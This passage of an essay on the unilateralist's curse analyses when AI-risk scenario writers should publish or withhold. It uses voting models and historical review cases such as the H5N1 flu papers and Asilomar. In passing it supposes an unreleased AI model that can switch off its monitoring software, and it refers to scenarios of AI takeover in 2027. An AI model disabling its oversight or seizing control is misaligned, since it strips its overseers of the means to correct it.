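This is one insider's impression of one movement. Six months before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the movement's largest donors, he also wrote that the movement was managing risks of harm fairly well. That judgment now looks poor, which is a reason to be careful with his view that people in the movement are generally too cautious. His point about blame is more convincing because it applies to almost anyone who has to approve other people's work.

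### Vetoes, silence and sole knowledge

The spoiler case applies to only one way of withholding a scenario, vetoing someone else's text. Reviewers can have such a veto, and so can co-authors who have agreed to publish only if all consent. The more people have a veto, the more good scenarios they will block.

A writer who stays silent is not a spoiler if others can still publish the same idea. The original curse then applies, and the group is biased towards publishing. Five people who each follow their own estimate will almost never all withhold a scenario with V* = +1, and even if they all raise their threshold to 1.1, they will all withhold it only about 5 percent of the time. One writer's silence therefore usually does the public little harm, but it can do a lot if the others are silent too because each expects someone else to speak.

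When only one person knows about a danger, their silence keeps it from everyone, as a veto would. But neither the curse nor its mirror image applies, because there is no group whose most extreme member could decide. Someone in this position who follows their own estimate will publish a V* = −1 scenario 16 percent of the time and withhold a V* = +1 scenario 16 percent of the time. They have no reason to lean toward publishing or withholding. A second opinion would still help by making their estimate more accurate.

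The same person can move between these positions. Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that an unreleased model can switch off the software that monitors it, and considers writing a scenario about this. At first nobody else knows, so the engineer can rely on their own estimate. After three colleagues learn of it, any of the four could publish, so each should raise their threshold for publishing. If the company then requires approval from its lawyers, press office and safety team, any one of them can block the text, so each should be slower to object than its own estimate suggests.

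### Counting caution twice

Writers who know about the curse may raise their threshold for publishing and also give reviewers a veto. Either measure makes sense alone, but using both corrects for the same bias twice.

Suppose four people could write a scenario, and each would send it to the same three reviewers. Any reviewer who estimates its value to be below zero stops it. The table compares this arrangement with publishing without review, using the same prior and independent errors as before. The last column gives the average gain per scenario across the prior.

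| Writers' threshold | Reviewers with vetoes | V* = +1 published | V* = −1 published | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Over 99% | 50% | 0.23 |
| 1 | None | 94% | 9% | 0.33 |
| 0 | Three | 60% | 0.2% | 0.26 |
| 1 | Three | 56% | Under 0.1% | 0.25 |

Writers who use both safeguards gain 0.25 on average, only slightly more than writers who use neither and less than a lone writer with no safeguards, who gains 0.28. Half of all scenarios in the prior would do good, but only about a fifth of all scenarios get published when writers use both safeguards.

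If the reviewers have vetoes, the best threshold for the writers is exactly 0. A writer's choice matters only when the other three writers stay silent and all three reviewers approve. With every threshold at 0, the other writers' three unfavorable judgments cancel the reviewers' three favorable ones, so the writer can go by their own estimate. Writers who raise their threshold to 1 will do better if they treat the reviewers' objections as advice rather than vetoes.

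Reviewers can make a similar mistake without using a formal veto. A reviewer who knows about the curse may discount a writer's enthusiasm because the person who wants to publish is probably the most optimistic. But if the writer has already allowed for this, the reviewer is discounting the same optimism twice. Writers can prevent this by telling reviewers their original estimate and how much they have lowered it.

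### Whether silence can wait

A defender of caution may reply that these errors are unequal, because a writer can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish. This is a good reason to wait if the writer expects to learn something and the scenario will be just as useful later.

Suppose a lone writer's estimate is +1. Publishing now is worth +0.5 on average, with a 24 percent chance of doing harm. If a year's wait would reveal V* exactly, the writer could then publish only if it was positive, which would be worth 0.60 on average, a gain of 0.10. But if the delay also reduces the scenario's effects, good and bad alike, by more than about 17 percent, the writer should publish now. A year's wait will actually reveal much less than the exact value of V*, so even a smaller reduction would make waiting a mistake.

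The case for waiting is strongest when delay makes publication safer. A writer who has found a weakness in hospital software can wait until it is fixed and then publish the full details. But every month of delay in publishing a warning about a sudden loss of office jobs in 2028 leaves workers and governments less time to prepare.

A decision to withhold a scenario can also be reversed only if somebody reconsiders it. A reviewer who blocks a draft usually has no duty to look at it again, and the writer may move on to other work, even after intending to publish later.

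### The unpublished 2027 chapter

When Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, he said he was releasing the story up to 2026 to get feedback that would help him write the rest. He meant to continue until it reached an ending such as extinction or utopia.

After ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said he had left the 2027 draft unfinished because takeover was difficult to write about. In April 2025, he wrote that he had "chickened out", in an introduction to *AI 2027* that a user named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The limits on public speculation that Alexander describes in *Introducing AI 2027* cannot explain the original decision, because Kokotajlo had not yet joined OpenAI. They may help explain why no sequel appeared while he worked there.

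These accounts are compatible, because a writer can want feedback, find the next part hard and be nervous about it. But none of them mentions a reviewer who stopped the chapter or a judgment that publishing it would do harm, so this is neither a spoiler case nor an example of applying the principle of conformity. "Chickened out" suggests fear, but he did not say what he was afraid of.

Without the missing chapter, readers could accept the published story and never consider the conclusion Kokotajlo had drawn from it. He wrote that many people who thought advanced AI was at least twenty years away had read the story and found it about right. He believed they had not noticed that AI systems with the abilities he described for 2026 would be strong evidence that far more drastic changes were close. He therefore put on record that the proper continuation had AI taking over in 2027.

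Much of what he did publish proved accurate. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen American restrictions on chip exports to China, AI systems that reason by writing notes to themselves, and useful AI assistants in 2026. He had expected far more AI propaganda than people have observed and overestimated how quickly companies could build new chip factories. This record would have given readers some reason to take a chapter on 2027 seriously, though he told Collier that he had to predict many more technological changes in *AI 2027*, which covers the same ground.

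The silence ended in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. People who first read about a possible 2027 takeover then had about two years to prepare, while readers in August 2021 would have had more than five. But *AI 2027* had several writers, supporting research and a much larger audience, and a confused chapter in 2021 might have discredited the better ones. Nobody knows whether the delay did more harm than good. Still, Kokotajlo could have avoided some of the harm by telling readers in one sentence in 2021 that he expected the story to lead to an AI takeover in 2027.

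### Dissenters who were right

Many people we now admire acted against the judgment of nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their principle of conformity. They write that important progress often came from "mavericks, dissidents, and visionaries", and that it is not at all clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed the principle.

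In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". The published paper leaves Galileo out but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have had to keep the papers secret.

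*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* develops this objection further. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the downsides, and that people who want someone to hold back should point to specific harms rather than a general rule.

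Some of these examples don't fit the model, because slaveholders and Nazis did not share the goals of the people who defied them. A commenter under the post says the same of Galileo and the Pentagon Papers, since the Church had different values and many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed. Another of the post's examples, Stanislav Petrov, arguably supports caution, because he did good by not passing on an alarming message. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack.

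Ellsberg is still a difficult example, mainly for the version of the principle that relies on an imagined vote. A person who uses a threshold instead can act against a large majority if their own evidence is strong enough, and they don't have to treat their colleagues' silence as a sincere judgment if those colleagues could go to prison for speaking.

### Memory, voters and luck

Bostrom and colleagues first reply that history may mislead us. People may remember unilateral acts that turned out well more easily than ones that turned out badly, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This is plausible, but rare and extreme successes could still outweigh the failures. If nine people each do one unit of harm and a tenth does twenty units of good, most of them were wrong to act, yet the world is eleven units better off. The reply therefore weakens the impression that dissenters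 are usually right, but it doesn't show that they do more harm than good overall. To settle that, someone would have to count the forgotten failures and estimate how much harm they did.

They also reply that the answer depends on who gets a vote. Ellsberg's colleagues might have voted against the leak, but the American public and opponents of the war elsewhere might have voted for it. The working paper also warns that the principle could help groups that are already powerful to act together. It gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, where society is better off if each boss is ready to break away. The same concern could apply to an AI company whose staff all deferred to one another about disclosing a danger, since people outside the company would bear much of the risk.

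Counting the wider public as voters lets the principle permit Ellsberg's leak, but it also makes the principle easier to evade. A writer can't ask the whole public whether to publish a secret without revealing it, so the writer has to imagine the vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that people may overestimate how far others share their views, so almost any writer who wants to publish could imagine a public that agrees.

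The working paper suggests that past dissenters may also have been lucky, as a gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll can still win. Such luck would be surprising over centuries of separate bets, but the bets may not have been separate. Each scientist or inventor who defied the majority was partly betting that science and technology would turn out well for humanity, and if that large bet succeeded, most of the smaller ones did too. This explanation is possible but hard to test with only one history.

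### Existing pressures to conform

The most useful reply for scenario writers is that the curse may have offset an opposite bias. If scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, a tendency to act alone may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Removing only one of two opposite biases can make things worse, which the working paper compares to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

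So the principle's value today depends on how strong the pressure to conform still is. Bostrom and colleagues think it has weakened in science, where people now win prizes for original work. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that this pressure is as permanent as human nature. The post mentions Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to agree with a group. It also mentions loyalty to friends and the many ways institutions punish dissent, from prison to loss of funding.

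Both views can be right about different writers. Someone who writes a financial newsletter gains readers by being alarming and original, so there may be little pressure to stay silent for the curse to offset. An employee of an AI company who could lose their job by speaking out is under a great deal of that pressure.

Suppose five people could publish a scenario with V* = +1, and fear of the consequences already makes each of them hold back unless their estimate is above 1.1. That happens to be the right threshold for five people, and at least one of them will publish about 95 percent of the time. If they then read about the curse and raise their thresholds by another 1.1, the chance falls to 46 percent. Someone who already dreads publishing should first work out how much of that dread is about harm to other people. The rest already makes them more cautious, so they should count it towards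 the threshold before adding any more.

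## Consulting others before publishing

A writer who raises their threshold for publishing without consulting anyone still has to guess what others think of the scenario, while asking them provides evidence. But the answers reduce the curse only if they affect whether the scenario is published, and some ways of ensuring this are much more reliable than others.

Suppose five people could each publish a scenario, their errors are independent, and the prior is the same as before. The table shows the chance that they publish a harmful scenario, the chance that they withhold a good one, and the average gain per scenario. A group that always knew V* would gain 0.40 on average.

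| How the five decide | V* = −1 published | V* = +1 withheld | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.1 | 9% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% | 0.36 |

Private thresholds do nearly as well as voting, even though the people using them never communicate. But a writer who sets one needs a fair idea of how many others could publish, how much estimates vary and what rule the others follow. Voters don't need to know any of this, which is a good practical reason to consult people instead of calculating alone.

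### Sharing reasons

The people who could publish a scenario can first share evidence and arguments to try to reach agreement. One may know the software it describes, while another knows how journalists tend to retell such stories. If they shared everything they knew and weighed it perfectly, they would do as well as a group that averages its members' estimates.

In theory, people who consult one another should also end up agreeing. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which shows that ideal reasoners cannot disagree if they start from the same prior and their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. But real people often start from different priors and may not report their conclusions honestly. Bostrom and colleagues observe that disagreements often persist after everyone has heard the relevant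 facts and had a chance to discuss them. Two writers could agree about who will read a scenario and still differ over whether frightened readers will demand new laws or give up.

If people still disagree after discussion, by default each decides for themselves, and the curse persists in a weaker form. If talking halved the size of everyone's errors but left them independent, at least one of the five would still publish the V* = −1 scenario 11 percent of the time. That is far better than 58 percent, but a group can improve on it by agreeing beforehand what to do if it can't reach a consensus. Waiting for unanimity would be a poor choice because it gives everyone a veto.

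### Deferring to an institution

People can also leave the decision to an institution that already has rules for making it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this when the curse would disappear if everyone deferred to it. They mention laws, informal customs and the screening that some scientific journals adopted for risky biology papers.

No institution oversees everyone who writes AI scenarios. The AI company Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards, partly because few earlier posts on the subject had offered rules that people and organizations could follow. But the policy applies only to Conjecture's staff.

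Bostrom and colleagues describe the same weakness in national laws. If each country decides for itself, the country with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Suppose five organizations could each publish the V* = −1 scenario, and each decides by majority vote among five of its staff. Each organization has a 3 percent chance of approving publication, but the chance that at least one will approve it is 15 percent.

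An institution may also have its own interests, so deferring to it can replace the writer's bias with the institution's. A company's lawyers could block a scenario because it embarrasses the company, and a newsletter's owner could approve one because it will attract subscribers.

### One designated decider

Bostrom and colleagues offer a deliberately arbitrary rule under which the tallest person who could carry out the initiative decides for everyone. This removes the group's bias, because tall people are no more likely than others to overestimate the value of publishing a scenario. The tallest person will still publish the V* = −1 scenario 16 percent of the time, since the rule makes no use of what the other four think. Bostrom and colleagues add that the rule gives no protection if the tallest person is biased, and that few people would accept it.

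A group can do better by letting someone with good judgment decide for everyone. If one of the five makes errors half the usual size and that person decides, the chance of publishing the harmful scenario falls to 2 percent, slightly below the figure for a majority vote among five ordinary judges. A respected editor with no stake in the outcome could make the decision for a group of scenario writers.

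But they would have trouble finding out whose judgment is that good. An editor can show a record of accurate forecasts or well-received articles, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether publication would do good, because people seldom find out whether it did.

### A majority vote

When several people could each carry out an initiative, Bostrom and colleagues advise them to promote a yes-or-no vote, defer to the majority's decision, and encourage others to do the same. They think people would accept this rule more readily than most other rules because majority voting is already familiar.

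A majority vote follows the middle estimate, so one extreme opinion cannot change the result. Suppose four people put the value of publishing a scenario at −0.5 and a fifth puts it at +3. The average is +0.2, which favors publishing, but a vote would reject the scenario by four to one. Averaging is better if the fifth person knows something important and reports it honestly, while voting is safer if that person may have exaggerated to get their way.

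*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that careful reasoners can make far fewer mistakes by voting. In its game, 15 scientists who cannot communicate release about 43 percent of bad papers and fail to release about 18 percent of good ones. If they vote honestly, they make each kind of mistake less than 2 percent of the time.

A simple majority rule gives equal weight to publishing a harmful scenario and withholding a good one. If four of the five must vote in favor, they publish the V* = −1 scenario only 0.3 percent of the time but withhold the V* = +1 scenario 18 percent of the time. When both kinds of scenario are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if publishing the harmful one is more than about five times as bad as withholding the good one. That may well be true of a new attack method but is unlikely for an ordinary forecast about jobs.

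### An imagined vote

A writer who cannot contact the others can try to imagine how they would vote, and publish only if a majority would be in favor. If every writer predicted the vote perfectly, the result would be the same as in a real vote. But the writer may have nothing to base the prediction on.

If a writer knows only their own estimate and thinks good and bad scenarios are equally common, an estimate of +1 should lead them to expect the others' estimates to average about +0.5. Any favorable estimate, however small, should lead them to predict a favorable majority. If all five writers acted on these predictions, they would make the same decisions as they would have without them, and the harmful scenario would still be published 58 percent of the time.

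To imagine the vote, a writer therefore needs other evidence about what the others think, such as earlier conversations or the reception of a similar story. Bostrom and colleagues think an imagined vote can reduce the curse even when predictions are imperfect, as long as the most optimistic people realize that they are unusually optimistic. If half of the writers with favorable estimates recognized that they were in the minority, the chance of publication would fall from 58 to about 34 percent. A writer with no evidence about the others should use a threshold instead.

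*Self censoring on AI x risk discussions* was written by someone who sometimes thinks of scenarios that make catastrophe seem more likely, and who wonders how much to hold back now that AI systems can read online conversations. They don't want to give a malicious person ideas, but they think it would be arrogant to assume that an AI powerful enough to be a threat wouldn't find the same ideas obvious. They also point out that chess players often go wrong by defending against imaginary threats. A knowledgeable colleague could at least tell them whether their ideas are as obvious as they suspect.

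### When some writers refuse to take part

Suppose ten people could publish the V* = −1 scenario. If all ten act on their own estimates, someone publishes it 82 percent of the time. If five of them accept a majority vote and the other five do not, the chance falls only to 59 percent. The five who refuse the vote would still publish it 58 percent of the time, so the chance would barely fall further even if the voters never published.

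An agreement works much better when nearly everyone joins. With nine voters and one holdout, the chance of publication is 16 percent, almost all of it because the holdout might publish alone. If the holdout joins too and publication requires six of the ten votes, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

The voters should also consider what people outside the group have decided. If five outsiders had the same idea and decided against publishing it, a vote of three to two in favor means that only three of the ten people who considered the scenario support publishing it. Even a unanimous vote by the group's five members would amount to a tie. This applies only if the outsiders really had the idea and were free to publish it.

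Researchers who study AI risk often know one another and could agree on a rule about consulting one another before publishing, but scenario writers in other fields, such as the author of an investment newsletter, would probably never hear of it.

### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues begin with everyone who could carry out the initiative, partly because they are often easy to identify. They then give several reasons to include more or fewer people.

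A vote among people who are able to act may leave out those who could have become able but decided against it. This would seriously distort a vote among scenario writers. Suppose ten people think of the V* = −1 scenario, and those who judge it harmful drop it without writing a draft. On average, 1.6 of the ten will write a draft, and they will always vote unanimously to publish. A writer should therefore look for someone who considered the same subject and chose not to write about it.

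Voters may also need relevant knowledge. A security researcher can judge whether a story reveals something new to an attacker, but may not know how legislators will respond to it. The writer needs advice on both, so a panel of only technical experts would miss much of what determines V*.

Writers can also consider the views of the people whom the scenario will affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could carry out an initiative. Two favor it, but almost all of the millions it would affect think it would do harm. It seems wrong to count only the three people's opinions. A scenario writer can't ask millions of people about an unpublished text, but can ask someone who knows their situation, such as a hospital administrator for a story about attacks on hospitals, or a trade union economist for one about mass unemployment.

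Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding anyone who intends to act whatever the group decides. Such a person would influence the others' decision without giving up any freedom in return, and excluding them gives people a reason to accept the rule. For scenarios, excluding them also keeps them from reading the draft.

Friends are easy to ask, but they tend to be kind about a writer's work and often share the writer's assumptions. The writer should consult at least one person who has criticized similar scenarios.

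### Asking without spreading the danger

Everyone who reads a draft becomes another person who could publish it. Suppose only one writer has the idea for the V* = −1 scenario. If they decide alone, there is a 16 percent chance they will publish it. If they show it to four people and all five then follow their own estimates, the chance that someone publishes it rises to 58 percent. If all five first agree to abide by a majority vote, it falls to 3 percent. The writer should get this agreement before showing anyone the dangerous part.

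Some readers will also pass on a text by accident or in breach of a promise. If each has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with five readers and 87 percent with a hundred. Wide circulation is fine for a plot or a forecast but not for a method of attack.

Most reviewers can judge what the story might achieve without knowing the attack method. The writer can tell them only that the story involves AI agents shutting down a city's hospitals through a software weakness that nobody seems to have reported. One trusted specialist can assess the method.

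A commenter on *Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open* doubts that publishing dangerous information does much good, because it has to reach "the right eyes" before it can help. An author who knows who the right people are can often reach them sooner with a private message.

### Collecting answers before discussion

The low error rates for voting depend on independent judgments. If the voters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority of five will approve the V* = −1 scenario 11 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. Averaging their estimates lowers this only to 10 percent. One person would approve it 16 percent of the time, so five people are only somewhat more reliable.

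A badly run discussion can add to the errors writers already share. If a well-known researcher speaks first, others may adopt that person's view without any new reason to. Writers could have a similar effect if they call the scenario important in a covering note and say they hope to release it next week.

It is therefore better for reviewers to write down their answers and reasons before they hear from the writer or one another. They can then discuss the scenario and vote again. If someone changed their mind because another reviewer pointed out that the idea was already public, the second vote is better informed. If people moved toward the majority without learning anything, the first vote is probably more reliable.

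The Delphi method, a technique for combining expert opinion, works on the same principle. Experts usually answer separately and often anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds.

### What scenario writers do now

Several groups already consult widely, and some have borrowed from these techniques. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used elements of the Delphi method with 20 experts when preparing its *Advanced AI possible futures*. The experts came from academia, civil society and government, and CFG deliberately excluded people who worked directly in industry. It shared a first draft in September 2024, held structured feedback sessions in November and took further comments until April 2025.

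CFG asked the experts whether the scenarios were plausible, what they left out and whether they represented the main actors properly. It also asked some of them about their specialties, such as asking biosecurity experts how advanced AI might contribute to biological weapons. In the early drafts, an AI arms race led to open conflict, but experts suggested that countries might instead settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings.

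CFG's account of its method mentions the unilateralist's curse as a reason for an international agreement on AI development, but does not apply the idea to CFG's own decision to publish. It also does not describe asking the experts whether any scenario should stay private.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play an unfolding crisis, and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens in technical work. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. It later added a second, more hopeful ending.

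Each tabletop exercise takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. The scenario begins in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project reports that past participants include researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. All sessions involve cyberattacks, most end with the creation of superintelligence, and a few escalate into a world war. The authors can learn from such an exercise how officials and executives might behave in a crisis, but not how the public will react to reading about one.

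Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is near, reviewed the text, so the group did not consult only its allies. After the release, the group offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed its view of an important forecast so much that it would have written the scenario substantially differently. Like the earlier exercises, these rewards served mainly to make the work more accurate. In describing the process, the group mentions no vote on whether to publish, although some reviewers may have given an opinion without being asked.

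AI Futures Project's next major scenario, *AI 2040*, similarly drew on conversations with policymakers, national security specialists and experts at AI companies, as well as more tabletop exercises. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July 2026, they said they would next respond to comments and critiques.

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a smaller event. Participants each wrote a scenario running from the present to superintelligence in five stages, then reviewed and revised the scenarios in groups of three. Their discussion questions included when they would expect superintelligence if a scenario had come true up to a given stage. Although they revised the scenarios together, each participant apparently decided separately whether to make theirs public. Six agreed to, three of them anonymously.

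According to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the AI strategy think tank Convergence Analysis set up the AI Scenarios Network in July 2024, and the network grew to more than 30 researchers from different organizations. The network's stated aims are to make scenario research better known and to argue for its importance in AI governance. CFG, which took part, calls it an informal study group where researchers regularly met to share ideas and critique each other's scenarios.

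The same people often review one another's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave CFG feedback while working on *AI 2027*. Zershaaneh Qureshi, whom CFG lists under Convergence Analysis, reviewed both projects. These contacts would make a vote fairly easy to organize, but such a group is also likely to share errors. Nothing suggests that Citrini's authors, who thanked only a proofreader, had any connection with this group.

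### Advice on accuracy and the decision to publish

All this evidence shows people seeking advice on accuracy and presentation, but none of it shows possible publishers deciding together whether to release a scenario.

Advice on accuracy can still improve that decision indirectly. Suppose half of the variance in a writer's estimate of V* comes from doubt about whether the scenario is plausible, and half from doubt about how readers will respond. If reviewers removed all the doubt about plausibility, a lone writer's chance of publishing the V* = −1 scenario would fall from 16 to 8 percent. To reduce it further, the writer would have to ask how readers are likely to respond.

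Reviewers may also assume that the writer has already decided to publish. Someone asked to correct a nearly finished draft will probably offer only corrections. A reviewer who thinks publishing it would be a mistake may feel it is too late or too rude to say so, and the writer may then take their corrections as approval.

### A modest procedure for scenario writers

No published proposal seems to ask scenario writers to decide together whether a scenario should be released. *How not to write the cookbook of doom* comes close. It suggests showing dangerous material to vetted people, but offers no way to settle disagreements. At least one reader of *AI 2027* has proposed something like academic peer review, in which experts, including skeptics, would have to vouch for a prominent scenario before its release. That would test quality, but a rigorous scenario can still do harm. The procedure below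 is an inference from the general methods Bostrom and colleagues describe.

A writer with a familiar plot or an ordinary forecast need only ask two people, ideally including a critic, whether publishing seems likely to do good. If the three decide by majority vote, the chance of publishing a scenario with V* = −1 is about 7 percent, compared with 16 percent for the writer alone. Four reviewers are worth the trouble for a text that contains a new attack method or could reach millions.

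The writer with the story about hospital software might consult another scenario writer, a security researcher, a hospital administrator and someone who once considered a similar story and dropped it. Before sharing anything sensitive, the writer would describe the subject in general terms and ask all four to keep it confidential and accept a majority decision. Each would then reply privately, giving reasons and saying what could change their mind.

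The five have more than two options. Suppose two of them prefer to publish the full version, two prefer to publish nothing, and one prefers a limited version that tells the story without the method. If everyone names only their favorite, the full version and publishing nothing tie with two votes each. But if the other four all rank the limited version second, it would beat either alternative by three votes to two. The writer should therefore ask people to compare the options in pairs. If the five voted only on the full version, they might reject it and publish nothing, even though most of them would rather publish the limited version than nothing.

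Voters should go by their own estimates without also raising their thresholds for publishing, because the vote already corrects for the most optimistic person. They should set a deadline for the vote and, if they decide to wait, a date to reconsider. Five people can read a short draft and vote within a week, and a long delay could leave the scenarios out of date. CFG spent about eight months on its scenarios and had to revise them as Chinese companies released new models.

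Consulting others can counter the unilateralist's curse only if the writer is willing to accept a decision not to publish. A writer who intends to publish regardless can still benefit from comments, but should tell reviewers that they are only giving advice. Otherwise, the reviewers may believe they have prevented a dangerous release and see no need to warn anyone who could limit the damage.

### Forum votes after publication

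If nobody consults the writer's peers before publication, readers can still vote a scenario down afterward, as Davis suggested. This helps only to the extent that the downvotes prevent harm.

If five possible publishers each follow their own estimate, the expected loss from a V* = −1 scenario is 0.58. A majority vote before release would reduce it to 0.03. If the scenario is instead published and readers vote it down so quickly that only a tenth of the harm occurs, the loss is about 0.06. Forum votes can therefore be nearly as useful as consultation for a misleading forecast that does harm only by reaching a large audience. For an attack method that one malicious reader can copy, the loss may stay close to 0.58 despite the votes.

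A forum has many more voters than a small panel, but they usually see a post's score before they vote, so their judgments are not independent. They may also vote for a scenario because they enjoyed it or agree with it, without considering how it will affect other readers. For a better check, a forum could let readers rate separately whether a post is good and whether it should be public, and hide the results for the first day.

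Many widely read scenarios do not start on a forum. *AI 2027* had its own website, and Citrini's essay spread from a newsletter through social media. Critics who reply to a post there, or share it to object, may only bring it more readers.

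## How review before publication has worked in other fields

Scenario writers have little experience of deciding together whether to publish, but physicists, biologists and AI companies have some. Several times since the 1970s, people who could have released something risky on their own have consulted others first, or a court or government has intervened.

### A court order against one magazine

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, wrote *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb from public documents and interviews. Early in 1979, the magazine's editors showed his draft to outside readers, and a copy reached the US Department of Energy. The department offered to help rewrite the article without the secret parts. The editors refused, and in March a federal judge ordered them not to publish. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage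 freedom of speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could help bring about nuclear war.

The order did not bind Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons. He put much of the same information into a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. In September, a small daily in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

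The court therefore delayed the information by about six months. It could not do more because too many people could work out the secret. Morland and Hansen did so without being physicists, so a foreign weapons laboratory probably could too, although a clear summary might have saved it time. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

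### A pause that biologists agreed on

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless bacterium might become dangerous and escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the kinds of experiments it considered most worrying.

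About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed rules for the scientists it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence of safety grew.

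In 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists to hold off on experiments, not on publishing. Any laboratory with the right skills could have ignored the request, but none seems to have done so. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders mostly knew one another, and many relied on the same funders. Scientists who waited also knew that their rivals were waiting and that a conference would soon reconsider the pause.

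People still disagree about whether the pause was necessary. Some of the scientists involved later thought they had exaggerated the danger. Others object that the people who wanted to do the experiments also wrote the rules, with little public involvement and almost no discussion of weapons.

### Journals as reviewers

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the paper raised fears that someone could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) describes the argument that followed. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. Others thought the paper helped only people who wanted to do harm.

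Stories also circulated of researchers who had thrown away virus stocks after surprising and possibly dangerous results, and had published nothing. If the stories are true, some people who could have published such findings had already decided against it, and the Australians had no way to count them.

In February 2003, after these arguments and the anthrax letters of 2001, a group of journal editors and scientists, including the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, issued a joint statement on publication and security. They accepted that a paper's possible harm may sometimes outweigh its benefits, and that an editor should then ask for changes or refuse to publish it. Editors appear to have rarely refused papers on these grounds.

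The statement gave editors a shared policy, but each still decided alone. If three journals independently judge a paper with V* = −1, an author who submits to them in turn will get it published 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a single journal. If all three refuse, the author can still post the paper online.

### The H5N1 flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases since 2003. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had produced a version that could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

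The US government, which had paid for the research, asked its biosecurity advisory board to examine both papers. In December the board advised the journals to publish the main conclusions without the details that would allow someone to repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, and in January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments. The pause lasted about a year.

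The board changed its mind in March, after reading revised versions and hearing more about the results. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One difficulty with its earlier advice was that nobody had a workable way to send the missing details only to those who needed them. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

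This review covered the two known teams and gave a divided group of experts a way to reach a decision. But it started after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his result in public. Armstrong adds that the researchers had relied on internal reviews and on colleagues with similar priorities. Such people might well share the researchers' errors.

Supporters of the work argued that the mutations all existed in nature already, though not together in one strain, so health officials could watch for them in wild birds. Opponents replied that publishing the sequences would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous flu. Lewis and colleagues consider the dispute largely unresolved, though the US government began checking proposed research of this kind before funding it.

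### Horsepox and the hundred scientists

In 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta made a horsepox virus in the laboratory. Horsepox does not cause disease in people and probably no longer exists in nature. The researchers hoped it could become a safer smallpox vaccine, but the same approach might also help someone recreate smallpox, which health workers had eradicated about 40 years earlier.

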